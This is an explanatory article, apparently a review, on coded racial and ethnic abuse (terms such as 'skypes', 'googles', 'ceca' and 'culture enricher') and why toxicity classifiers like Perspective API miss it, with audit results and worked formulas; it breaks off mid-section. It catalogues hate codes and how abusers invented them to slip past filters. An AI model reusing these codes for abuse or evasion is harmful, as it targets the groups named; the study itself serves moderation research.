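# Coded racial and ethnic abuse, and why general toxicity classifiers miss it

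## Coded racial abuse and the systems that score text for toxicity

Coded racial abuse is hostile writing about a racial or ethnic group that replaces the group's name and familiar slurs with a word, symbol or phrase that has a harmless ordinary meaning. Only readers who know the code recognize the attack, and the software that websites use to find abusive comments tends to rate it as harmless.

In a typical tweet from 2016, a Twitter user argued that if there had to be a welfare state, the money should go to "our own", and added, "No Skypes, googles, or yahoos." Someone who knows these words only as company names could take the tweet for a complaint about subsidies to technology firms. Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online*, an early report on the code, explained that "skypes" meant Jews, while "googles" and "yahoos" replaced slurs for Black and Hispanic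 people.

The code words were still in use as company names. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, gathered about a quarter of a million English tweets containing words from the code, and many were small talk, such as one from a user glad to have a family "that always skypes me for family dinner". In another tweet, the writer warned a racist that people now knew what the words meant and that the account would not last long. The writer used the terms in their coded sense, but against the abusers, so Magu and colleagues labelled the tweet benign. A program that only searched for "skypes" would wrongly flag both tweets as abusive.

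Quartz reported that users of the message board 4chan invented the code in response to abuse-detection software from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Quartz expected the software to learn from context whether "google" meant the company. That was too optimistic, at least for coded terms in general. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) found that Jigsaw's scoring service, Perspective API, gave hateful sentences far lower scores when a coded term replaced the name of the group.

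### Toxicity, hate speech and code

Perspective scores toxicity, not hate speech. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech depends on whom the speech attacks. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an act of discrimination that denies its targets equal opportunities and rights. Insults hurled at a referee are toxic but aren't hate speech. In theory, toxicity includes hate speech, but in practice the two don't always overlap. The welfare tweet attacks three ethnic groups in language that is hardly rude.

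Another problem with Jigsaw's definition is that whether a comment would make someone leave depends on the reader, as coded terms show. A Jewish reader who knows the code might well leave on seeing "Skypes", but a reader who does not know it would carry on. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a long critique of the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that the definition treats a reaction that varies between readers as though it were a property of the text.

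Researchers also divide abuse by its wording, and most later work follows the distinction drawn in *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). Explicit abuse is recognisable from the words alone, through slurs, profanity, threats or direct insults. Implicit abuse works through stereotype, irony, allusion or code. The label "implicit" does not indicate severity. One of the paper's examples is a call to murder Jews, which counts as implicit only because the writer used the code word "skypes" for Jews.

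Coded abuse is a form of implicit abuse that readers can understand only if they already know the code. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) illustrates implicit hate with the sentence "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." Every word has its dictionary meaning, and a reader with ordinary knowledge of the world can work out the insult. Nobody can work out "yahoos" that way, although the surrounding words may hint that something is off.

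Some coded terms are also dogwhistles, which send one message to the general audience and another to an in-group, so that the speaker can deny the second. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people understand as "worldly" but a few understand as "Jewish".

### From labelled posts to a decision

A general classifier learns from mixed abusive text to score any post. Annotators first label each training post as abusive or not. Several people usually label each post, and the majority decides. ElSherief and colleagues had three paid workers sort each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate. At least two agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. A majority label hides that disagreement, and when a post uses a coded term, the outvoted annotator may be the only one who knew what it meant.

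Most annotators may not know a term's coded meaning. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) asked 62 crowd workers whether sentences contained a dogwhistle. Half of the 100 sentences did, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The workers were right 66.8% of the time, even though, unlike annotators labelling general abuse, they knew they were looking for dogwhistles.

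*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw trained the model that went live in ten new languages in December 2021. Jigsaw first trained it to fill in short stretches of text blanked out of web pages and comments, with the comments drawn from a private collection of about 4.6 billion. This stage uses no labels and teaches the model how words go together. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million records, most of them in English, that human annotators had labelled for toxicity.

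In the labelled stage the model reads a post and produces a number *p* between 0 and 1. The training program compares *p* with the label *y*, which in the simplest case is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, and computes a penalty:

loss = −[*y* · ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) · ln(1 − *p*)]

If annotators called a post toxic and the model gave it a score of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the model gave it 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The training program then adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the penalty, and repeats this across millions of posts. When annotators have marked a coded attack as harmless, a high score is penalized, so training pushes the score down.

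Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, said its first toxicity model scored text by how similar it was to comments that people had called toxic. Such a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page from a machine learning course, most training comments that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, and the model began to flag harmless comments containing such words. In the 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services still rely on words like "black" when they predict hate speech. A model that does this gives too much weight to a group's name, and it loses that cue when an attack replaces the name with a code word.

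The last step is to turn the score into a decision, but the meaning of the score is unclear. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub thread, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that reading in the 2026 critique. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section, and argue that a score tracks neither how many annotators would agree nor how severe the comment is.

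Users of toxicity classifiers pick a threshold score. Researchers often use 0.7. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the manual for an add-on to a comment system, gives a default of 0.8, above which the software rejects the comment. Other sites send high-scoring comments to a human moderator. In both cases, comments below the threshold appear without anyone at the site looking at them. Moderators who review flagged comments will notice false alarms, but they won't learn about abuse the classifier missed unless a reader complains.

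### Three kinds of system

Perspective is a dedicated toxicity model whose makers fixed its definition of toxicity when they trained it. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw set up, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

Commercial moderation services from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon sort text into fixed categories. Customers send in text and get scores back, but cannot see the model or its training data. These services are not clearly separate from dedicated models, since Jigsaw also runs Perspective as a closed service, and Hartmann and colleagues audited it alongside products from those four companies in 2025.

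An operator can give a large language model a policy written in plain words along with each post, and the model judges the post against that policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were built for this. Kruk and colleagues gave language models a definition of dogwhistles, the hidden meaning of one term and up to ten sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used the term in its coded sense. A moderator who hears of a new code can add it to such a prompt the same day, whereas a conventional classifier needs labelled examples and another round of training. But whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as abuse, and Hartmann and colleagues point out in the 2026 critique that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

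### Counting the mistakes

The standard measures of error all come from one small table. The counts below are from Magu and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on 1,999 tweets, all containing a word from the 2016 code. Its only input was the set of common words in each tweet, without their order. They trained it on nine tenths of the tweets and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested every tweet.

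| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 873 | 175 | 1,048 |
| Harmless tweets | 236 | 715 | 951 |

The miss rate is the share of abusive posts that the system fails to flag, here 175 of 1,048, or 16.7%. Recall is one minus that, 83.3%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, 236 of 951, or 24.8%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are abusive: 873 of 1,109, or 78.7%. The F1 score combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

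F1 = 2 × (0.787 × 0.833) / (0.787 + 0.833) = 0.81

That is less impressive than it sounds. A program that flagged every tweet in this collection would get an F1 score of 0.69, because more than half the tweets are abusive.

The mix of posts matters even more for precision. Magu and colleagues kept labelling tweets until abusive and harmless ones were roughly balanced, which is sensible for training but doesn't match the mix on any real site. Suppose only 1 in 100 posts containing these words were abusive, and the two error rates stayed the same. Out of 10,000 posts, the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 abusive ones but also flag about 2,457 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 78.7% to about 3%. A precision or F1 figure therefore means little without the share of abusive posts in the test, while miss and false-alarm rates are less affected by changes in the mix.

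### Perspective API and its closure

Many of the published measurements of toxicity come from Perspective, an API that Jigsaw launched in 2017 after work with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Other programs sent it a short text, and it returned scores for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. It was free and quick, came to cover 18 languages, and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Its users included the *New York Times*.

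Researchers liked Perspective for the same reasons. In the 2026 critique, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 18 were critiques of the tool, 83 tested it as a classifier, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter the training text of language models and 61 used it to grade what such models wrote. In all these uses, its design was poorly suited to coded language because it scored each text in isolation, with no information about the writer, the target or the conversation. Knowing readers often rely on that information to tell which sense of a word is meant.

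Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no help with migration. On the support forum for Discourse, a discussion-board program, a user who asked about the closure was advised to switch to general language models.

Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers, which had already caused problems for research. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) report Jigsaw's statement that it could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice. They also measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them offensively. When they rescored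 the same prompts with a later version of the model, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring the same texts also changed the order of the 37 language models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective results from different dates are not comparable, and that the shutdown makes the problem permanent because nobody will be able to reproduce or check a score. They object that Jigsaw replaced old versions of the model without labelling or keeping them, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in the model when a score rose or fell. They do not object to the retraining itself. Slurs and codes change, and a model frozen in 2017 would have fallen further behind every year.

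The rescoring result supports this argument well, but other parts of the critique have weaker support. It is a position paper, and its claim that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate relies on the 2025 audit, which has the same lead author. The paper also acknowledges that Perspective did better than academic models on real-world posts, though poorly in absolute terms, and that Perspective's failures look numerous partly because Jigsaw published enough for outsiders to find them.

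A public archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets lets people compare a successor with the old service on the same material. The archive is less useful for studying coded terms, because from January 2027 nobody will be able to submit a newly coined term to Perspective, or put a code word into an old sentence to see how far the score drops.

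## How coded terms are formed: evidence from glossaries and linguistic studies

In 2014 the US congressman Paul Ryan complained on a radio programme of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", and of generations of men who did not work. He never mentioned race, but Barbara Lee, another member of Congress, soon called the remark a "thinly veiled racial attack". Some listeners heard a comment on urban poverty, while others heard a stereotype of Black men as lazy.

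Henderson and McCready, in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (2019), use Ryan's remark to explain how one sentence can do both. They argue that a sentence conveys a message about the world and also signals the speaker's persona, the kind of person the speaker comes across as. A listener who knows how certain politicians talk hears "inner cities", forms a view of Ryan's attitude to race, and therefore thinks it more likely that the phrase means Black neighbourhoods. A listener who does not pick up the persona has no reason to look for a second meaning and takes the phrase literally.

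Some dogwhistles convey only the speaker's persona. In the 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power", a phrase from an evangelical hymn. People who knew the hymn could recognise a fellow evangelical, but the sentence meant the same to them as to everyone else. Henderson and McCready call this an identifying dogwhistle. "Inner city" is an enriching dogwhistle, because it also changes the message for people who recognise it. "Skypes" in an abusive tweet is enriching too, since a reader who misses the code doesn't know whom the tweet attacks.

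The speaker can deny the second meaning because the words don't ordinarily carry it. Ryan could say he meant cities, and a critic would have to argue from Ryan's politics and from who else talks that way. In *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, Fus-Holmedal (2025) suggests that dogwhistles share this deniability with generic stereotypes (sweeping claims about a group) and racial figleaves (remarks such as "I'm not racist, but" that give cover to an openly racist statement).

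Henderson and McCready put the speaker's calculation into a formula from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people. For one listener and one persona *p*, the social payoff of a message *m* is:

payoff = P(*p* | *m*) + *v*ₛ · P(*p* | *m*) + *v*ₗ · P(*p* | *m*)

After hearing message *m*, the listener believes the speaker has persona *p* with probability P(*p* | *m*). The speaker values having that persona at *v*ₛ, and the listener values it at *v*ₗ. The full version adds up the payoffs for every persona the message might signal.

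Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speaker and sympathisers value a racist persona at 1 and opponents value it at −3. A sympathiser who knows the code is 80% sure of the persona, so the speaker's payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 2.4. An opponent who doesn't know the code thinks the persona only 5% likely, so the payoff is 0.05 × (1 + 1 − 3) = −0.05. With five such opponents for every sympathiser, the speaker's total is still positive, at 2.15. If the opponents learn the code and also become 80% sure, the payoff from each falls to −0.8 and the total to −1.6. A speaker who denies the persona is trying to lower that 80%.

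The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks that some dogwhistles have no in-group that is aware of them. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Saul distinguishes overt codes, which insiders consciously understand, from covert effects, which work on people who do not notice them. Neo-Nazis use 88 as an overt code for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter, though 88 on a sweatshirt may just be a graduation year. Henderson and McCready's account fits overt codes better, because it depends on listeners working out who the speaker is.

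Saul had argued earlier, in *Dogwhistles, political manipulation, and philosophy of language*, that people can also dogwhistle without intending to. One case in the 2024 article shows how hard it is to tell whether a dogwhistle is intentional. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn tweeted support for an artist whose mural showed hook-nosed bankers, a classic antisemitic image. Saul, who is half Jewish, at first thought Corbyn must have recognised the image, but became unsure after many friends in the UK saw nothing antisemitic in the mural, even when Saul pointed it out.

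### The routes from a word to a group

Linguists had mostly studied dogwhistles a few at a time before Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 in English, with more than 1,000 spellings and variants. They drew on academic papers, news coverage, blogs and volunteer-run wikis. Each entry includes the hidden meaning, an explanation with its source, and at least one real example with its context. They labelled 193 entries as formal or offline, the kind of phrase a mainstream politician might use, and 147 as informal or online. They later used the glossary to test Perspective and the language model GPT-3.

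Mendelsohn and colleagues also recorded how each term works. They counted 87 entries that only signal something about the speaker. Another 118, including "law and order", refer to a concept such as a policy or a conspiracy theory. The remaining 135 stand for a target group. The table lists the five ways a term comes to stand for a group. It also includes symbols, which they count among the signals about the speaker. The numbers cover every kind of target, including transgender people.

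| Route | Entries | Example | Target group in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype used as a name | 64 | "cosmopolitan" | Jews |
| Stereotype used as a description | 34 | "inner city" | Black Americans |
| Arbitrary substitute | 23 | "googles" | Black people |
| Named person or institution | 10 | George Soros | Jews |
| Sound-alike | 4 | "skypes" | Jews |
| Symbol | 35 | triple parentheses | Jews |

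Coded terms most often come from stereotypes. People don't need to agree on the meaning in advance because the association already exists. A reader who knows the old stereotype that Jews have no loyalty to any country can guess that "cosmopolitan" in a hostile speech refers to Jews, even if they have never seen the word used that way.

The 2016 search-engine code, which its inventors on 4chan called "Operation Google", did need an agreement. According to BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, they used "Google" as an insult so that Google's software would filter out the company's name. The Daily Dot described the same plan and added that users disputed the list of words among themselves and that many had begun using the words in earnest. The prank conflicted with the goal of evading filters, because if the software had started treating "google" as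 a slur, the word would no longer have hidden the abuse.

Some of the words on the list aren't arbitrary. CTech's *Skypes, Skittles, and Yahoos*, reporting on a paper by Gabriel Weimann, traces "skypes" to its similarity in sound to an antisemitic slur. "Skittles", for Muslims, alludes to a comparison that Donald Trump Jr. made between refugees and the sweets during the 2016 election campaign. The list therefore contains an arbitrary word, a sound-alike and an allusion to the news, so working out one of them would not have shown someone how to work out the next.

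Coded abuse can use symbols instead of words. Quartz reported that in the summer of 2016 the far right marked people as Jewish by putting three parentheses on each side of their names, and that a browser extension helped the practice spread. Magu and colleagues found that many people who used "skype" as a code word also used the parentheses, often to bully the person named. Because the parentheses also identify a target, they don't fit neatly among signals about the speaker. Classifiers can miss them because punctuation is often removed when text is cleaned. Magu and colleagues did this to the tweets before training their classifier, which would normally delete the parentheses.

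A named person can stand for a whole group, a type of code that Mendelsohn and colleagues call the "Bogeyman". Their example for Jews is the financier George Soros. Saul points out in the Oxford University Press article that this sort of code is impossible to avoid, because Soros is a real person who has done things worth discussing. A filter that blocked his name would also block those discussions.

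### Local slang and ironic praise

Nearly all of the glossary comes from the United States, and the same expression can have different targets elsewhere. Saul gives the example of "grooming", the methods child abusers use to gain a victim's trust. People in the US mainly use "groomer" to smear LGBTQ people, while those in the UK mainly use "grooming gang" to spread a stereotype of Pakistani men.

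Singapore's "ceca" does not fit any of the glossary's routes well. It began as the abbreviation for the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement between India and Singapore. The agreement came into force on 1 August 2005, according to Black Dot Research's *Is Temasek Holdings' new CEO part of CECA?*. Resentment grew when people lost their jobs during the pandemic. The Diplomat's *Why Have Singaporeans Turned Against Indian Professionals* (2020) describes social media users blaming the agreement for the number of Indian professionals in the country. In August 2020, Singapore's trade ministry said that the agreement gave Indian nationals no right to residency or citizenship and did not oblige Singapore to grant work passes automatically (MTI, 2020).

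Online comments show "Ceca" shifting in meaning from the treaty to people. A Facebook user quoted in The Korea Times' pandemic-era report *Are Singaporean workers really losing jobs to Indian expats* wrote, "Our jobs are taken by Ceca!", which could mean the agreement or the people. An August 2020 comment reproduced in *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) clearly refers to a person, at least to readers of Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore. It advises a "ceca" to keep quiet or get beaten up. *LionGuard* defines the word as a slur for people of Indian nationality and calls it a synecdoche, a figure of speech that names a thing by something connected with it.

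By 2021 at least one user had extended the word from nationality to ethnicity. Black Dot Research's *Was a "CECA youth" behind the planned attacks on two Singapore mosques?* (2021) checked a Facebook post that applied the label to a 16-year-old Singaporean of Indian ethnicity whom the authorities had detained. The agreement itself is still a political issue. In 2025 a minister accused an opposition politician of having made racist statements about it in parliament, according to Mothership's *Shanmugam jabs Leong Mun Wai for past racist comments* (2025). A classifier for Singapore therefore has to distinguish criticism of a trade agreement from abuse of Indians, when both may use the term "CECA" and some speakers may intend both.

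The Swedish term "culture enricher" (*kulturberikare*) is praise turned into an insult. Swedish anti-racists had argued that immigration enriched the country's culture, for example through new food and folk dance. In the 1980s and 1990s, neo-Nazis began using the phrase to mock them, with the meaning "immigrant". Åkerlund (2021), in *Dog whistling far-right code words*, collected 2,336 uses of the phrase and related forms from 287 websites, dating from 1999 to 2020. The largest category, 35% of the collection, was reports of crimes by immigrants. Some writers said that robbers or rapists had "culturally enriched" their victims. Because every word in the phrase is positive, readers have to notice the irony to recognize the insult.

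Some users defended calling immigrants "culture enrichers". One wrote on the discussion forum Flashback in 2005 that the phrase was fine because it was the establishment's own definition. Another user there called it a neutral term that tolerant people could use to avoid slurs. Other people used the phrase without knowing its history. In 2009, a commenter on a personal blog cheerfully mentioned that "the culture enrichers" had opened a shop nearby with a huge choice of food.

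### Evasion and slang

A post can puzzle outsiders even when its writer wasn't trying to hide anything. Foo and Khoo also discuss "sinkie", a self-deprecating word that Singaporeans use for themselves. A model trained mostly on American text is no more likely to recognize "sinkie" than "ceca". Both are community slang that the forum's users understand, and neither came from a deliberate campaign to evade filters like Operation Google.

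*Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, a philosophical reply to Saul and others, emphasises a community's habits of speech. This helps in classifying "ceca", because whether a term is a dogwhistle depends on who is listening as well as on the word. On a forum where everyone knows the slur, it isn't a dogwhistle, because there is no out-group in the audience to deceive. A politician who used the same word before a mixed audience could be dogwhistling.

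Other codes were meant to hide their meaning from people rather than software. "Culture enricher" appeared in neo-Nazi papers before the web existed, and politicians who said "inner city" had to worry about how voters and journalists would react. People who chose a word to get past a filter have a reason to drop it once the filter catches it, whereas slang that nobody meant to hide should last longer, giving people who maintain classifiers time to collect examples. This is an inference from the motives, and none of these studies tested it. The distinction can also shift, since forum users may start using familiar slang to disguise abuse once moderators begin to remove the plainer insults.

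### How a code spreads and wears out

Over half of the uses of the expression Åkerlund found were on Flashback, a forum that nearly a third of Sweden's population is thought to use. They appeared in its sections on cooking, cars and relationships, and several members said they had learned the expression there. Åkerlund calls the forum a gateway between the far right and the mainstream.

Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Who leads?*, tested whether codes really travel in that direction. They compared Flashback with Familjeliv, a milder forum about family life, from 2010 to 2024, and followed three Swedish expressions: "enrich", "globalist" and "re-migration", which insiders use for deportation. To find the hidden meanings, they used a survey in which 900 Swedes had replaced each expression in a sentence with words that they thought meant the same. A language model then turned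 the replacements, and the forum posts containing the expression, into vectors, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings. The measure of how strongly a forum used the hidden meaning in a given quarter was:

intensity = 1 − arccos(*s*) / π

Here *s* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If *s* is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, a third of the maximum of 180, and the intensity is 0.67. An intensity near 1 means people were using "re-migration" in much the same contexts as "deportation".

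Changes in intensity on Flashback helped to predict later changes on Familjeliv, but not the reverse. Boholm and colleagues describe the support for their hypotheses as partial, and the data from Familjeliv, the milder forum, are sparse. "Globalist" appeared there only 122 times in the whole period, and the researchers had to fill in a value for quarters with no uses. The result also doesn't show that Flashback caused the changes on Familjeliv, since both forums might have been reacting to the same news, with Flashback reacting sooner.

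Sayeed and colleagues (2024), in *The utility of (political) dogwhistles*, describe an idealised life cycle in which a dogwhistle rises and then declines. They weigh its benefit to users against its deniability, using the terms sensitivity and specificity from medical testing. Sensitivity is roughly how reliably the in-group picks up the hidden message, and specificity is how reliably everyone else misses it. A code known only to its inventors reaches hardly anyone. Spreading it raises sensitivity but risks lowering specificity, and once everybody knows the code, its users can no longer deny the hidden message.

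The standard example of a coded appeal losing its effect is the Willie Horton advertisement, which George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign used against Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. It showed the face of Horton, a Black man convicted of murder who had committed further violent crimes while on temporary release from prison under Massachusetts law, but it did not mention race. The political psychologist Tali Mendelberg found that seeing the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to vote for Bush, but that this effect began to disappear once the civil rights campaigner Jesse Jackson drew attention to the role of race in it. Mendelberg also argued that Dukakis might have won if the election had been two weeks later, which is much harder to establish than the weakening of the effect.

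Mendelsohn and colleagues found some evidence of the same decline in congressional speeches. They scored each speaker from liberal to conservative by their votes, then averaged the scores of those who said "Willie Horton". The average was extremely conservative in 1988 but soon moved towards the liberal end. They conclude that the name no longer worked as a dogwhistle. Its new users were probably discussing the advertisement as an example of racism, though counting uses of the name cannot confirm that. Other phrases became more associated with conservatives, "property rights" from the 1960s and "welfare reform" only from the 1990s.

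The Horton advertisement is only a partial guide to codes on the internet. Saul classes it as a covert effect, which fails when the people it works on become aware of it. People who use "skypes" already know what they mean, so they can keep using the term even after exposure lets outsiders recognise it. In Sweden, the results of exposure were mixed. Mainstream use of "culture enricher" peaked in 2008 and 2009, when the news media exposed politicians from the far-right Sweden Democrats who had used it, and never reached that level again. But much of the peak came from that coverage, and almost 39% of all the mainstream uses in the collection criticised hate. Åkerlund suspects that shorter variants such as "enrichers" took over, but did not collect them.

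### What a glossary cannot count

A glossary entry is good evidence that someone has used a term in its coded sense, but it doesn't show how common the term is or how often people use it abusively. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that for most of their entries, the harmless meaning may well be more common. Antisemites use "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as codes, but most people who write those words are writing about finance. Some terms come from the target groups themselves. "Goy" is a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites adopted as a signal to each other, and a system that treats it as suspicious will flag Jewish writers.

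The number of entries is no guide to the amount of abuse either. The glossary has 76 entries under "racist", mostly anti-Black, and 73 under "antisemitic", but only 6 under "anti-Latino" and 3 under "anti-Asian". These counts may reflect which codes English-language journalists and wiki editors have written about more than how often people attack each group. The compilers were outsiders to nearly all the communities concerned, and insiders had no wish to help, since confirming a code would spoil it. The glossary also doesn't record how many people know each term.

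The frequency counts do not show what share of a term's uses are abusive. Boholm and colleagues found "globalist" about 48 times per million words on Flashback and 2.5 on Familjeliv, but those figures include every use of the word, whatever the writer meant. Åkerlund read each post and discarded the literal uses, such as a description of a local museum as "culturally enriching", but reports only the number of posts that remained. Measuring the abusive share would require labelling a random sample of posts containing the term, with the sample size fixed in advance. Magu and colleagues balanced their sample instead, so it cannot be used to estimate how often "skypes" meant Jews.

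## Controlled tests: how often classifiers miss coded and implicit abuse

Mendelsohn and colleagues used their glossary to measure how much a coded term changes the score Perspective gives a hateful sentence. They took the sentences from HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021 to find specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. Many are templates with a gap for a group's name, such as "[group] are disgusting".

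The researchers chose 237 hateful templates and filled each gap with a standard label (such as "Jew"), a slur, or a dogwhistle. The dogwhistles for Black people included "thug" and "welfare queen", and those for Jews included "globalist" and "coastal elite". The researchers also used terms for transgender people, which brought the total to 7,665 sentences. Perspective scored these for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack.

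### Swapping one word

Real coded posts differ from real explicit posts in topic, length, swearing and other ways, any of which could explain a difference in score. Sentences built from the same template differ only in the inserted term, so that term must account for any difference in their scores. On average, sentences with dogwhistles scored lower than sentences with standard labels or slurs on all three attributes and for all three target groups.

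The researchers reported average scores, not the share of sentences that scored below a threshold, so we can't calculate a miss rate from their results. The test is also easier than real coded abuse in one respect, because the rest of each sentence is openly hostile. "Globalists are disgusting" is insulting even if "globalists" is read literally, whereas the tweet about welfare and "Skypes" had no openly hostile wording to raise its score.

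Part of the drop may be justified. Someone who writes that coastal elites are disgusting may just mean rich people in New York and California. Most readers would take the comment literally, and Perspective is supposed to estimate how readers would take it. A classifier that scored this comment as highly as the same sentence about Jews would flag a lot of ordinary political abuse. The swap shows that Perspective loses a cue when the group's name disappears, but not what the right score would have been.

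Surprisingly, the slurs scored lower on average than the standard labels, and the gap was largest for antisemitic slurs. The n-word was an exception, and nearly always raised the score above that of the same sentence with "Black". Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective did not recognise some of the other slurs as names for groups, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model can miss a slur, as it can a code word, because it never learned which group the word refers to.

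In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch, by sending messages to private channels and recording which ones it held back. They picked 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through and checked that none contained a slur. When they replaced the name of each group with a slur for it, AutoMod caught all 110.

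AutoMod caught few hateful messages that contained no slurs. In tests from December 2024 to January 2025, it flagged 6% of the hateful messages from the *Latent Hatred* collection of implicit hate at its strictest setting. Its filter for race, ethnicity and religion caught 12.3% of the hateful messages on those subjects. To test whether AutoMod considers the conversation, the researchers sent 100 hateful messages on their own and then mixed with 100 harmless ones. It blocked the same 35 hateful messages both times. This is a weak test of context, because unrelated harmless messages don't help explain what a hateful one means.

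### Five commercial services

The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues gives miss rates for five commercial services, including Perspective. The auditors sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated the main tests in the summer.

Two of the auditors' datasets consist largely of implicit abuse. ToxiGen contains short statements about minority groups, most of them written by a language model. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts and concentrates on stereotypes. For comparison, the auditors used Civil Comments, which contains longer and more explicit reader comments. They balanced each dataset between hateful and harmless texts. The table gives the percentage of hateful texts that each service missed and the percentage of harmless texts that it flagged.

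| Service | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: false alarms | SBIC: missed | SBIC: false alarms | Civil Comments: missed | Civil Comments: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75.4 | 1.2 | 55.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 3.3 |
| Microsoft | 63.9 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| OpenAI | about 54 | 5.6 | 53.4 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Amazon | 51.9 | 7.2 | 25.1 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Google | 35.5 | 39.1 | 22.4 | 50.3 | 1.8 | 58.4 |

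The ToxiGen miss rate for OpenAI is a correction. On a balanced dataset, the two error rates determine the accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false-alarm rate) / 2

The audit reports a miss rate of 33.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6% for OpenAI, which would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but it reports OpenAI's accuracy as 70.3%. The same calculation matches the reported accuracy for the other four services. If OpenAI's accuracy and false-alarm rate are right, its miss rate must have been about 54%.

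All five services missed a larger share of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and SBIC than in Civil Comments. Google's low miss rates are misleading because it also flagged so much harmless text. On ToxiGen, Google missed less than half as many hateful statements as Perspective, but it made nearly as many mistakes overall at the thresholds the auditors used. The share of hateful texts missed and the share of harmless texts flagged add up to 75% for Google and 77% for Perspective. For a program that flags posts at random, they add up to 100%.

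Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw published that dataset. Its comments also average 48 words, compared with 18 in ToxiGen, and the auditors found that every service seemed to do better on longer texts. So the gap between the columns may not be due to implicit wording alone.

A fourth dataset, HateXplain, helps rule out length as the whole explanation. Its posts are explicit but average only 19 words, and no service missed more than about 21% of the hateful ones. But the services also flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless posts, which suggests that they gave high scores to nearly everything in the dataset.

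OpenAI's results show how much the miss rate depends on the threshold. The audit reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure does not depend on a threshold. OpenAI's AUC was 87.3% on HateXplain and 87.2% on ToxiGen, so its classifier ranked hateful texts above harmless ones about equally well in both datasets. Yet it missed 8.9% of the hateful posts in HateXplain and about 54% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. This would be expected if implicit texts, both hateful and harmless, got lower scores and more of them fell below the threshold.

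A site owner could therefore catch more implicit abuse by lowering the threshold. Perspective could use a lower threshold on ToxiGen, where it flagged hardly any harmless statements and had an AUC of 82.9%, compared with 65.0% for Google. But the same site will also receive posts like those in HateXplain, where a lower threshold would cause more false alarms, so one threshold can't suit both kinds of text.

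### How much of the missed abuse was coded

To find out why the services failed, the auditors hid words in the misclassified texts and measured how each word affected the score. Two auditors then read a sample of 1,086 hateful texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had missed, and assigned a reason for each miss.

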